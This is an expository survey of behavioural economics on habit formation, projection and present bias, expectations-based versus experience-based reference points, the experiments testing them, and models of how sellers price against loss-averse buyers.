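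### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy's addict has an internal habit and foresees all its effects on her. She treats the full price of the good as its market price plus the money value of the future harm from consuming it. In the square-root illustration, a sophisticated person who does not discount the future settles at 3.125 units, a quarter of what the short-sighted person buys. Each unit costs her 0.2 and reduces her enjoyment next period by 0.2. Her enjoyment exceeds her spending by 0.625 each period.

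Researchers who study harmful addictions usually find tolerance and reinforcement. Tolerance means that a given amount satisfies people less if they have consumed more in the past, as in the fall from 3.16 to 2.24 in the table. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later.

A higher marginal utility is not enough to produce reinforcement in someone who looks ahead, because a larger stock may also make each further unit more harmful. When utility is quadratic, Becker and Murphy show that past consumption raises present consumption only if

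(ρ + 2δ) · u_cS > −u_SS

ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. u_cS is how much an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of consuming, and −u_SS is how fast the harm from each extra unit of stock mounts. Suppose u_cS = 1, −u_SS = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05. If δ = 0.1, the left side is 0.25, and she consumes less after a period of heavy use even though she craves the good more. If δ = 0.2, the left side is 0.45, and she consumes more. Faster decay and greater impatience both make reinforcement more likely, because both reduce the weight of future harm in her decision. For someone who ignores the future entirely, any positive u_cS is enough. Economists call the property adjacent complementarity, a term from Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal's 1973 work on habits.

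Strong reinforcement can make a steady state unstable. The stock is steady when consumption replaces what decays, so that c = δS. Suppose that δ = 0.2 and that her best choice at each stock is c = 0.3S − 1. The stock is then steady at 10. If it is 11, she consumes 2.3 while 2.2 decays, so the stock and her consumption both grow. If it is 9, she consumes 1.7 while 1.8 decays, so both fall until she consumes nothing.

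Becker and Murphy add that reinforcement may weaken at high levels, which gives a second, stable steady state where heavy users end up. Few people then consume small amounts of a highly addictive good for long, and Becker and Murphy see this pattern in cigarettes and cocaine. In the model, a temporary event can also have permanent effects. For example, a soldier starts using heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam and is past the threshold by the time he comes home. In fact, most veterans who had become addicted did stop.

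Rabin objects that the analysis concentrates on whether someone already addicted would choose to stay addicted. People begin unaddicted, and for tobacco or alcohol the mistake may well be starting. Later researchers did model the decision to start.

### Misjudging one's own future tastes

Loewenstein and colleagues propose that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias. If her state is now S′ and will be S, her prediction of her later utility is

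(1 − θ)·u(c, S) + θ·u(c, S′)

(The paper's symbol for θ is α.) At θ = 0 she is sophisticated, and at θ = 1 she is naive. A newcomer with θ = 0.5 who imagines being used to 10 units predicts a utility of 2.70, but the true figure is 2.24. She also predicts that a cut to 6 would leave her with 1.72, but it would leave her with 1. She therefore underestimates both how much the pleasure will fade and how much utility she would lose by cutting back.

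If she goes on buying at a price of 0.2 per unit and does not discount the future, her long-run position depends heavily on θ:

| θ | Units bought each period | Utility after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 |

The evidence covers several kinds of taste. People who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In another experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten when the snack arrived. The figure was 42% for hungry workers who expected to be full, and 56% for full workers who expected to be hungry. If the 78% and 26% reflect true preferences, these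 last two groups anticipated 69% and 58% of the change in their preferences, respectively. The snack result is more telling because everyone has long experience of hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to this pattern, since people expect to get used to it but often find it increasingly irritating.

When a person has a fixed lifetime income to spend and is building up a habit, projection bias makes her plan to spend it too fast. As her habit grows, she departs from her plan and, under a common assumption about utility, spends even more than she intended. Income becomes more valuable to her than she expected, so she may decide to work longer. All of these results are proved, but the last two only for a life of three periods.

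### Knowing the habit and giving in to it

A person can predict her tastes perfectly and still consume more than she wanted to. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2001) combines Becker and Murphy's habit stock with present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now. The smoker multiplies all future utility by an additional factor b below 1, so she is always more impatient about today than about any later day. The condition for reinforcement has the same form as it does without present bias, except that b multiplies the side measuring future harm, so the threshold is 30% lower at b = 0.7.

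Gruber and Kőszegi also call people sophisticated or naive, but they are describing how well people foresee their own self-control. Their naive smoker knows that cigarettes will increase her craving but wrongly believes that she will be patient enough to stop next month. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. A sophisticated smoker may look for ways to bind herself to her plan. In one study, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked beyond their daily limit, which would be pointless for someone who could simply follow her plan.

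Present bias and projection bias call for different remedies. Accurate information about how habits form could help a person with projection bias, who misjudges her future tastes, but it would do little for a person with present bias who already knows how the habit forms and smokes anyway.

### After an announcement and after a surprise

Suppose an employer promises a raise and then withdraws the promise before paying anything. If expectations set the reference point, the employee feels a loss even though her pay has not changed. If past experience sets it, she feels no loss. Now suppose she has known for a year that her pay will fall. In Kőszegi and Rabin's original model, she feels no loss when the cut arrives, and in their later model, she feels it mostly when she hears the news. If past experience sets the reference point, she feels the full loss on the day her pay falls, however long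 the notice.

The differences show up in what people buy when prices change. Kőszegi and Rabin's consumer always picks her preferred plan and values a good at 100. She has been buying it at 60 when the price rises to 120. If she knows about the increase in advance, she plans to stop buying and does so the day it takes effect. If she doesn't, she is still attached to the good and would pay up to 130, so she buys it once more and stops only after her expectations adjust.

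If the price per unit rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the naive buyer in the square-root illustration instead cuts her consumption from 12.5 to 10.25 at once and then gradually to 8, whether or not anyone warned her of the rise. The total cut is twice the immediate one. Becker and Murphy derive the same pattern for rational addicts, who respond more to a lasting price change in the long run than at first.

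A sophisticated buyer who learns of the price increase one period ahead starts cutting her purchases before it happens, from 3.125 units to 2.80, because a smaller habit will benefit her when the good costs more. If she doesn't know about the increase in advance, she cuts to 2.56 when it happens.

| | Warned of a price rise | Surprised by a price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations (preferred plan) | No change beforehand, then an immediate stop | May buy once more, then stops |
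| Habit, naive | No change beforehand, then a gradual fall | The same gradual fall |
| Habit, sophisticated | Starts to fall beforehand | Falls gradually from the day of the rise |

An early fall in consumption would thus be a sign that people foresee the habit. Gruber and Kőszegi looked for one in the months between a state passing a cigarette tax and the tax taking effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months, apparently because people stocked up. But records of how much women smoked around the time they gave birth showed a fall in consumption about as large as the response to a tax already in force.

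That result is evidence against complete short-sightedness, but against little else. Gruber and Kőszegi point out that the present-biased smoker in their model also cuts down in advance, and that their data cannot distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's. They calculate that the best tax would still be at least a dollar a pack higher if their model is the right one.

Even the fall itself is now in doubt. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, studied 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009 and found that news coverage, antismoking funding and smoking bans all increased around the same time. Once they controlled for these and for tobacco companies' political donations, the response to the announcement disappeared. They conclude only that a tax announcement is a poor way to find out whether smokers ignore future prices, because so much else changes with it.

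## Testing which reference point people use

A worker who has earned $50,000 a year for a decade probably expects to earn $50,000 next year. She will therefore count a salary of $45,000 as a loss whether her reference point comes from her expectations or from her experience. The two are hard to tell apart in most data on ordinary choices, because people base their expectations largely on their experience.

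Habits are also hard to test for, because fixed differences in taste can look like habits. Suppose half the people in a town drink ten coffees a week, the other half drink two, and nobody's tastes ever change. A researcher who compares them will find that last week's coffee predicts this week's perfectly, even though past coffee has no effect on what anyone wants now. Recommender logs have the same problem, since a user who watched cooking videos last month and still watches them may simply like cooking.

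Researchers therefore look for changes that break or create these links. A random change in what people expect, with their past held fixed, should alter their choices only if expectations matter. An announcement changes people's expectations before they have any new experience, and researchers can also use it to test whether people plan for the habits they are forming. A temporary shock, such as a month's discount or a few weeks with an AI assistant, changes people's experience. If they still behave differently after it ends, their lasting tastes cannot be the reason, though they may have learned about the product rather than formed a habit.

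### Effort and expected pay

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, randomly varied how much students in Bonn expected to earn. Participants counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a task chosen for being dull and pointless. Each correct table added 20 cents to their earnings, and they could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each participant picked one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card promising her earnings from the task, and the other a card promising a fixed sum, which was €3 for 60 people and €7 for another 60. Participants opened their envelopes only after they had stopped working.

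In the textbook theory the fixed sum makes no difference, because working longer doesn't change it. But suppose expectations set the reference point. Someone who stops at €5 when the fixed sum is €7 will be disappointed if she draws her earnings, and someone who carries on to €9 will be disappointed if she draws the fixed sum. Both have a reason to stop nearer to €7. If w is the payment per table, one more table is worth

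w/2 + (w/4)η(λ − 1) while her earnings are below the fixed sum, and

w/2 − (w/4)η(λ − 1) once they are above it.

With w = 20 cents, η = 1 and λ = 2, the return is 15 cents while her earnings are below the fixed sum and 5 cents once they are above it. A higher fixed sum keeps the return at 15 cents for longer, so she should work more.

People in the €3 group earned €7.37 on average before stopping, and people in the €7 group earned €9.22, which is 25% more. Many also stopped exactly at their group's fixed sum. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3, compared with 1.7% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at €7, compared with 3.3% of the €3 group.

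The result also limits how strong loss aversion can be in this task. At λ = 3, the formula gives another table no value once earnings pass the fixed sum, so nobody should have continued past that point. Most of the €3 group did continue, which implies that η(λ − 1) was below 2 for most of them.

To check whether people stopped at €3 only because they kept seeing the number, Abeler and colleagues reworded the cards for another 60 people as "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros", and cut the show-up fee by €5 to compensate. The number 3 appeared nowhere, but stopping at €3 still removed any chance of disappointment, and 13.3% did so. For a further 60 people, the cards offered either the earnings alone or the earnings plus €3. The number was as prominent as before, but stopping at €3 no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3.3% stopped there.

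Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, is less convinced. Participants did not know that other people had a different fixed sum, so they may have read theirs as a hint about how much work was normal. Some of the gap between the groups also came from people who stopped below €3 or above €7, where the fixed sum should have had no effect. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 318 people, the effect was 36% of its original size, with a p-value of 0.16. This means that if the fixed sum had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

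A design that removes the hint gave a stranger result. In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) told some participants that they had a one-half chance of receiving their earnings and would otherwise receive either $0 or $14. Everyone in these groups saw both sums, and only the odds differed. Raising the chance of $14 should have made people work more. Instead, effort fell sharply when the chance rose from one eighth to two eighths, then recovered at three eighths to slightly above its starting level. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this.

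Personal equilibrium is consistent with the result if people do not always choose their preferred plan, because the theory then allows effort to rise, fall or stay the same. An optimiser therefore cannot use the theory to plan, since it does not predict which of these will happen.

### Keeping a mug or swapping it

The other main test concerns the endowment effect, the tendency of people who have just received an object to keep it when they could swap it for something of similar value. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute this to the attachment effect. If they are right, people who expect a chance to swap should be less attached to the object.

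Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave 45 people a mug and flipped a coin in front of them to decide whether they would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. According to Heffetz, 77% of those with the 10% chance chose to keep the mug, against 43% of those with the 90% chance. In an earlier version with 63 people, who did not see that their odds were random, the pattern was reversed, with 38% of those with the 10% chance and 71% of those with the 90% chance keeping the mug. Ericson and Fuster suggest that people who learned they probably couldn't swap may have inferred that the mug was the worse item.

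The first result is surprisingly large, even if the theory is right. Heffetz solves the model for this experiment, and his solution implies that, with η = 1 and λ = 3, a person with a 10% chance of swapping keeps the mug if she values it at least half as much as the pen. With a 90% chance, she keeps it if she values it at least two thirds as much, assuming she follows her preferred plan. Only people in the narrow range between these thresholds should respond, yet the two groups differed by 34 percentage points. The theory allows a larger response if people settle on other equilibria, since planning to swap is then self-consistent even for someone who values the mug at 1.7 times the pen.

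Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership from the experiment. Each of 102 participants tossed a coin that assigned them a mug or a pen. Some then had a 99% chance of going home with the assigned item and a 1% chance of choosing for themselves, while the others had the reverse odds. A quiz checked that everyone understood. People tended to choose the item the coin had assigned them, but no more often when they were almost certain to receive it. A second experiment, with 434 people, found only small differences, often in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

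In the published version, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), Heffetz and List conclude that assigning someone an item can affect her choice but that expectations don't play a large role. Their samples are big enough to rule out an effect of 34 points. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports another failed prediction, from experimental markets in which some people were forced to exchange. People should have become more willing to exchange by choice as a forced exchange became more likely, but the results were inconsistent with this prediction.

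Experiments that ask people to name a price have given the theory more support. Ericson and Fuster also asked 112 people how much money they would accept for an item, and the answers changed as predicted. Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with 262 people and found an effect 69% as large, with a p-value of 0.055.

Heffetz suggests that the results may conflict because only Ericson and Fuster's participants had absorbed the odds, although both groups knew them. Ericson and Fuster's participants heard the instructions aloud, stepped through them on a screen and saw the odds drawn as a picture, whereas Heffetz and List's participants only read a sheet of paper. Heffetz therefore had people roll a die 18 times, colour a square blue if a 4 came up and red if it did not, and describe in words how likely each outcome felt. A 4 on a later roll would decide who got to choose, or who didn't.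 A comparison group did the same exercise with odd and even numbers, which had no bearing on their own odds of getting to choose.

The table pools data from these experiments and earlier ones, covering 822 people in total. Each figure is how many percentage points the coin's assignment added to the share of people who chose a given item.

| | Assigned item probably final | Free choice probable |
|---|---|---|
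| No demonstration, or irrelevant odds | 7 | 21 |
| Demonstration of the relevant odds | 20 | 2 |

Only the second row fits the theory, and the difference between the rows has a p-value of 0.02. Heffetz did not predict the size of the effect in advance and presents the exercise as exploratory. The preferred-plan version with η = 1 and λ = 3 also predicts no change between the odds he used, one in six and five in six. Two further experiments, with 127 and 120 people, added similar demonstrations to the counting task and found no significant effect on effort.

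If Heffetz is right, telling people the odds of an outcome may not move their reference point, even if they understand those odds perfectly. To move it, an optimiser would have to make the outcome feel real to them.

### Differences between people

All of these tests assume that everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that this assumption can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. By the formula for the counting task, someone with λ = 0.5, who feels gains more strongly than losses, values another table at 7.5 cents below the fixed sum and 12.5 cents above it. Raising the sum from €3 to €7 therefore lowers the value of each table from 12.5 to 7.5 cents while her earnings are between those amounts. For someone with λ = 2, the value rises from 5 to 15 cents. A group containing both types could show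 almost no average response even though every member was reacting to her expectations.

The same reversal occurs with the mug. When a swap is unlikely, a person with λ = 0.5 keeps the mug only if it is worth at least a third more to her than the pen, so she appears to have the opposite of an endowment effect.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured each participant's attitude to gains and losses, then ran experiments on work and exchange. They found large differences between people and evidence against universal loss aversion. Once they accounted for these differences, people responded as expectations-based theories predict. Earlier versions of the project reported similar results. *Heterogeneity of Loss Aversion and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2018) used 607 subjects, and *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* added an exact replication.

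This study is the best evidence so far that expectations set reference points, because it tests a prediction about which people will move in which direction, and that can't be tested with an average. Lorenz Goette and Charles Sprenger, who worked on this study, had also worked on the experiment with the puzzling dip in effort. A mixture of types could in principle produce such a dip, since some people would work less as the odds improved and others would work more, and the two effects need not cancel at every step.

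### Whether a standard has to be noticeable

People often have several possible reference points, and they may use the one that is easiest to see. In the preliminary draft *Varying reference-point salience*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) tested this with 4,790 jumps from professional ski-jumping competitions. Fifty jumpers start the main event, and the best 30 in its first round go on to the final, where the prize money is. Qualifying results don't count in the main event, but a jumper who came 30th in qualifying may expect to reach the final, and one who came 31st may not.

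Until 2017 the ten leading jumpers skipped qualifying, so the jumper who was effectively 30th was listed as 20th. The rules then changed to make everyone qualify, and the 30th jumper was listed as 30th. The athletes could work out their true position in both periods, but it was obvious only in the second.

After the change, jumpers ranked 30th were about 30 percentage points more likely to reach the final than those ranked 31st (p = 0.008). Before it, the gap was 7.5 points and could easily have been chance. The jumpers ranked 30th also jumped further after the change, so biased judges are unlikely to explain the result. The evidence that the rule change caused the difference is weaker. Krumer and colleagues estimate that the gap grew by 18 to 22 points, with p-values between 0.044 and 0.081, and the post-change comparison of 30th and 31st place uses 89 jumps.

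Krumer and colleagues did not ask the jumpers what they expected. They assume that a jumper who expects to succeed has more to lose and so tries harder, but loss aversion could also have predicted the opposite. Studies of golf and basketball have used it to explain why players who are slightly behind try harder, although the basketball finding did not hold up in other settings. The ski-jumping result is therefore better evidence that a visible threshold affects performance than that disappointed expectations cause the effect.

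### Past income as the standard

Unemployment benefits are useful for testing backward-looking reference points because they fall in steps, on dates that people know in advance. In *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2017) studied a November 2005 reform in Hungary that replaced a single step down in benefits with two but kept the system as generous overall.

In their model, the reference point is a person's average income over the last N periods. *参照点依存ジョブ・サーチ* (2018), a Japanese summary of the study, gives this rule and the same gain–loss formula that Kőszegi and Rabin use. Suppose N = 5 and someone who earned 100 before losing her job now receives 50. In her first period out of work, her income is 50 below her reference point. The next period, her average has dropped to 90, so the gap is 40. It continues to shrink by 10 each period and is gone after five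 periods. With an adaptive reference point that keeps a share α of its previous value each period, the gap would shrink by a constant proportion and never quite close.

A newly unemployed person therefore searches hard, because a job would end a painful loss, and searches less as she gets used to having less money. When a benefit cut approaches, she foresees another loss and searches harder. After the cut, she adapts to the lower benefit and searches less again. She looks ahead in deciding how hard to search, even though the standard she judges her income by depends only on the past.

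The decline in search effort after the cut distinguishes this model from the alternatives. In the usual search model without reference points, people search harder as a cut approaches but have no reason to ease off once it has happened. An expectations-based reference point does not easily produce the decline either, because people who have long expected a cut feel no new loss to recover from when it happens.

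DellaVigna and colleagues found that their reference-dependent model fitted the rate at which Hungarians left unemployment substantially better than most versions of the standard model, and better than a habit formation model. They estimate that the reference point adjusts slowly and that people are very impatient, probably because of present bias. Another model also fits well, but they set it aside because it conflicts with other evidence.

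Rates of leaving unemployment can mislead because the people who find work most easily leave first, so those who remain may seem to search less even if nobody has changed how hard they search. DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers* by following individuals, asking 6,349 benefit recipients in Germany about their search twice a week for four months. Individuals' effort was flat at first, rose until benefits ran out and then fell. Reference dependence captures that pattern well, but so does a model in which the cost of searching changes the longer someone is out of work, so the survey does not settle which explanation is right.

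There are many more estimates for consumption habits, and they disagree. *Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova, 2017) collected 597 estimates from 81 studies. The strength of a habit is roughly the share of past consumption that a person deducts from present consumption. This share was 0.5 in the square-root illustration. The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, but studies of whole economies averaged 0.6 and studies of individual households only 0.1. The household figure is closer to what an optimiser needs, because an optimiser acts on individuals. However, that figure is an average over consumption in general, and a particular good such as tobacco may create much stronger habits.

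### Whether people foresee their habits

An experimenter can change the price alone, unlike a state that announces a tobacco tax. *Sophisticated Policy with Naive Agents* reports a multi-year experiment that varied the price of piped water for nearly 1,500 rural customers in Vietnam.

The test of foresight uses an Euler equation, which holds when a person cannot do better by shifting a little consumption from one period to another. For a sophisticated person, who knows that water use is habit-forming, the equation includes the effect of today's use on how much she will want tomorrow, so the price she expects later affects how much she uses now. The equation for a naive person leaves out this effect. The data rejected the sophisticated model in favour of the naive one.

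Customers' response to a price change was nearly three times as large in the long run as in the short run, compared with twice as large in the square-root illustration. If a habit lasts one period and demand is linear, as in that illustration, a ratio of three means that each extra unit used last period raises this period's use by about two thirds of a unit, a strong habit compared with the household average of 0.1. Asking people beforehand what piped water was worth to them would have understated its later value by nearly two thirds, so a customer who came to value it at 30 might have offered little more than 10.

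The mistake affects pricing too. Suppose a utility charges a fixed fee plus a price per unit and wants to help poorer customers. If it ignores the habit, it sets the unit price too high, which lowers welfare by up to 8%.

*Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, found evidence of foresight in an experiment on handwashing in India. Households received soap dispensers with sensors that recorded each use. Monitoring and rewards both increased handwashing, and the increase lasted after they ended, as it should if people had formed a habit. The researchers also told some households that monitoring would begin later. Those households washed their hands more before it began, as if building up the habit in preparation.

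The findings for phones look more like those for water than those for soap. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid people to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped. Participants seemed to give little thought to how using their phones now would make them want to use them more later. Many also used less when they could set limits on themselves, which points to a separate self-control problem. In the paper's model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

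One plausible reason for the difference is that families who receive a soap dispenser and reports on their handwashing know they are trying to build a habit, while people who turn on a tap or open an app are usually thinking about something else. Three experiments are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

### Which model to use in which setting

The evidence does not support a single reference-point rule for every setting, so the choice of rule depends on what the optimiser controls and how long the person is exposed to it.

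| Setting | Model to start from | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice soon after a promise or a quoted price | Expectations, with λ varying between people | Average effects are often small or absent |
| A lasting change in pay or benefits | Adaptive reference point that moves slowly | Changing search costs also fit the German survey |
| Repeated use of a service | Habit stock with a naive user | Habit strength varies greatly between goods |
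| A habit the person is trying to build | Habit stock with a user who foresees at least part of it | One experiment on handwashing |
| A visible rank or threshold | That threshold, if people notice it | One sport, and no direct measure of expectations |

For the first setting, λ = 3 for everyone is a poor default because it wrongly predicts that nearly everyone in the Bonn counting experiment would stop at the fixed sum. A spread of values, with some below 1, fits the experiments better. A modeller also has to decide whether the person has only heard what will happen or has had time to absorb it.

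Few of these experiments directly compare the two kinds of standard, and a person may well use both. An employee can be disappointed by a raise smaller than her employer promised and still take a year to get used to the extra money. Where the evidence doesn't settle which rule people use, the modeller can solve the model under each and see whether the answer changes, as it did for the free trial.

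## Solving the model when a seller controls expectations

A shop that holds occasional sales gives its customers a reason to expect that they will end up with its product. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, work out how a profit-maximising monopolist would take advantage of that expectation. Their model has three steps:

1. The seller commits to a list of possible prices and the probability of each.
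2. The buyer sees the list and plans at which prices to buy, which sets her reference point.
3. A random draw sets the price, and she decides whether to buy one unit. If she is indifferent, she buys.

The buyer and seller both know the good's value to the buyer, v. The buyer follows her preferred personal equilibrium, the best plan that she will actually carry out. She never pays more than v when she knows the price in advance, so a fixed price cannot earn the seller more than v, although random prices can.

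### The attachment effect

Heidhues and Kőszegi begin with a simplified version in which the buyer is loss-averse about the good but not about money. Paying p then costs her (1 + η)p whatever she expected to pay. Suppose she expected to get the good with probability q. If she buys it, she gets v, plus a gain of (1 − q)ηv because she might have gone without. If she doesn't buy it, she feels a loss of qηλv. She therefore buys when

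p ≤ (1 + η + η(λ − 1)q)v / (1 + η)

With η = 1, λ = 3 and v = 100, the right-hand side is 100(1 + q). The attachment effect raises the most she will pay from 100, if she expected to go without the good, to 200, if she was certain of getting it.

Now suppose the seller charges 100, 125, 150 or 175, each with probability one quarter. To see which plans she would carry out, start from the lowest price:

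- At 100 she buys even if she had planned never to buy, because her limit is 100 when q = 0. She cannot credibly plan never to buy.
- She therefore knows that she has at least a one-quarter chance of buying, which raises her limit to at least 125. She cannot plan to refuse 125.
- Buying at both 100 and 125 makes q at least one half, so her limit is at least 150 and she cannot plan to refuse that price either.
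- By the same reasoning, q is now at least three quarters, and she will pay 175.

The only plan left is to buy at every price, and she will carry it out because her limit is 200 when q = 1. She pays 137.5 on average for something worth 100 to her. Each price only has to be likely enough to make her buy at the next higher one, so the seller gains by using more and smaller steps. With n equally likely prices, evenly spaced in the same way, the average price is 150 − 50/n.

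Real buyers are probably harder to influence than the buyer with λ = 3. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite an experiment by Ericson and Fuster in which people would pay 20–30% more for an item if they had expected an 80–90% chance of being able to get it instead of a 10–20% chance. A similar experiment by another researcher did not find the effect. At the midpoints of those ranges, the formula with λ = 3 predicts an increase of about 61%. A λ of roughly 1.6 to 1.9 would match the 20–30% increase, and the highest average price the seller could approach would then be about 115 to 123 instead of 150. For a buyer with λ = 0.5, one of the gain-loving people that Campos-Mercade and colleagues found in their experiments, expecting the good lowers her limit from 100 to 75, so the scheme would backfire.

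### Sales and a regular price

Loss aversion about money makes the seller's task harder. A buyer who expected to spend nothing now feels the payment as a loss, so the highest price she cannot resist falls from 100 to 50. Once she expects to pay 50, she also feels any higher price as a loss. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that random prices are still more profitable than a fixed price for any η above 0 and any λ above 1.

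A two-price illustration shows why. Suppose the seller charges 50 a quarter of the time and 130 otherwise.

| Her plan | Would she carry it out? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | No, she would buy at 50 | 0 |
| Buy only at 50 | Yes | −43.75 |
| Buy at 50 and at 130 | Yes | −40 |

If she buys only at the sale price, she usually goes without a good she had some hope of getting. If she buys at both prices, she always gets the good, and her only disappointment is paying 130 when she might have paid 50. She prefers the second plan, and the seller earns 110 on average.

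He can earn more by using a range of sale prices, for the same reason that four prices did better than one in the simplified version. With these parameters, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that the best sale prices run from 50 to about 81, with density

(1 + ηλ) / [η(λ − 1)(v + p)] = 2 / (100 + p)

The seller then holds sales about 38% of the time and charges a single regular price otherwise. That regular price is about 147 in their plotted example, but the formula in their appendix gives about 156 for the same sale prices. Average revenue is about 116 with the lower regular price and about 122 with the higher one.

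The regular price works differently from the sale prices. In the two-price illustration, a buyer who had planned to buy only at 50 would refuse anything above about 69, so she could turn down the regular price of 130 on the day. She agrees to it in advance because buying at every price removes the uncertainty about whether she will get the good. A regular price that varied would add uncertainty about how much she will pay, and bad surprises would hurt her more than good ones would please her. She would then accept only a lower average price, so the seller keeps the regular price fixed.

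Even though she is fully rational, she can't hold to the plan that would make her best off, and she knows it. By the time she sees a price of 50, her expectations are fixed, and buying is at least as good as leaving. But because she knows she will buy at 50, she expects to get the good, and that expectation makes it painful to go without it when the price is 130. She doesn't take this effect into account in the shop, because by then she can't change what she expected. She would pay up to 40 in advance to have someone keep her out of the shop. Heidhues and Kőszegi call the sales manipulative in this sense, and prove that the buyer in their model would always have been better off expecting never to buy and then not buying.

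The scheme can make it profitable to produce a good that costs more than it is worth to the buyer. If the good in the illustration costs 105 to make, the seller still earns 5 per unit, although the buyer values it at only 100. A law against selling below cost would rule out the sale price of 50, and the seller would then stop making the good.

The model's price pattern looks a lot like supermarket pricing. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite studies in which supermarket prices changed every two or three weeks, usually for a temporary sale, while regular prices changed about once a year. During sales lasting several weeks, the sale price of the median type of product changed in 48.7% of weeks, compared with 6.1% for the regular price. But the temporary prices averaged only 22% below the regular price, whereas the model's sale prices, between 50 and 81, are 45–66% below its regular price of 147. Weaker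 loss aversion would make the model's discounts smaller.

Other theories also explain sales. In one, a shop cuts its price now and then to reach customers who will not pay the regular price. Such a sale uses up some future demand, so the shop has to earn more during it than on an ordinary day. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the seller instead earns less during the sale and makes up the difference at the regular price. They know of no systematic evidence on which periods are more profitable. They also admit that their model cannot explain furniture shops that are permanently "on sale" from a regular price they almost never charge.

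### What the result depends on

The model requires the seller to commit to holding sales. Once the buyer in the two-price illustration expects to buy at either price, she would pay up to 155, so a myopic seller who could choose again would skip the sale. If she foresaw this, she would stop counting on the sale and would not become attached to the good. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume commitment and defend it as a simple way to represent a patient seller who protects his reputation.

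The buyer must also judge the good and the money separately. If she netted one against the other, she would pay at most v whatever she expected, and the seller would charge v. The regular price also requires that she feel some gain or loss about money. In a variant where only the good produces gains and losses, the seller uses only sale prices, spread evenly between 100 and 200.

The prediction that every customer would do better never to buy relies on the seller knowing exactly what the good is worth to each of them. When valuations vary, customers who value it at far more than the highest price are better off buying. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that some customers who value it less would still be better off if they could stick to a plan never to buy.

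So far the buyer has also learned the price without effort, but having to make an effort could protect her. If checking the price costs her more than 50, she can credibly plan to stay at home, because not even a free sample would make the trip worthwhile. The seller then returns to a fixed price. If checking takes little effort, he can still draw her in by occasionally charging nothing, although real free samples also attract people who would never pay for the product. Supermarket customers are especially vulnerable because they see the price while shopping for other things.

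Competition protects the consumer if two sellers with the same production costs announce their price lists before she chooses a shop. She would avoid a seller whose list would leave her worse off, so both charge a fixed price equal to their cost. She is only partly protected if her only alternative is a cheaper, less attractive product. Suppose that product is worth 40 to her and costs 20. She will always buy at least that, so the monopolist can exploit only the 60 of extra value that his product offers. His sale prices run from 50 to about 69, and his regular price is about 108 if the plotted example is right.

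### When buyers resent price surprises

Spiegler (2011), in *Monopoly Pricing when Consumers are Antagonized by Unexpected Price Increases*, starts from the same psychology and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, customers dislike paying more than they expected but do not experience going without the product as a loss. Each customer has one reference price, drawn at random from the prices the seller charges, as if she remembered a single visit to the shop or had heard about a friend's visit. If today's price is higher than her reference price, each dollar of the difference lowers her willingness to pay by k dollars.

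Suppose customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 40. If customers did not mind surprises, he would charge 60 when his cost was low and 70 when it was high. With k = 0.5, Spiegler's formulas give 63.3 and 66.3. The seller raises his low price so that fewer people remember a bargain, and lowers his high price so that it upsets them less. If the two costs are 20 and 30, he charges 62.5 at either cost.

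Spiegler proves that random prices never increase the seller's profit in this model. He also proves that, as long as customers' dislike of surprises is not too strong, a seller whose prices vary charges less on average than if customers didn't mind surprises. In the example with costs of 20 and 40, the average price falls from 65 to 64.8.

Prices vary even less when demand changes instead of cost. Suppose the cost is always 30 but the highest valuation alternates between 90 and 110. A seller whose customers did not mind surprises would again charge 60 and 70, but Spiegler's seller charges 64.4 and 65.4. His profit margin at the high price is larger than when a high cost caused the increase, so he loses more profit with each customer who leaves out of resentment. People tend to think it unfair for a shop to raise its price because demand has gone up, but Spiegler says the match with his result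 is a coincidence, since his customers have no sense of fairness.

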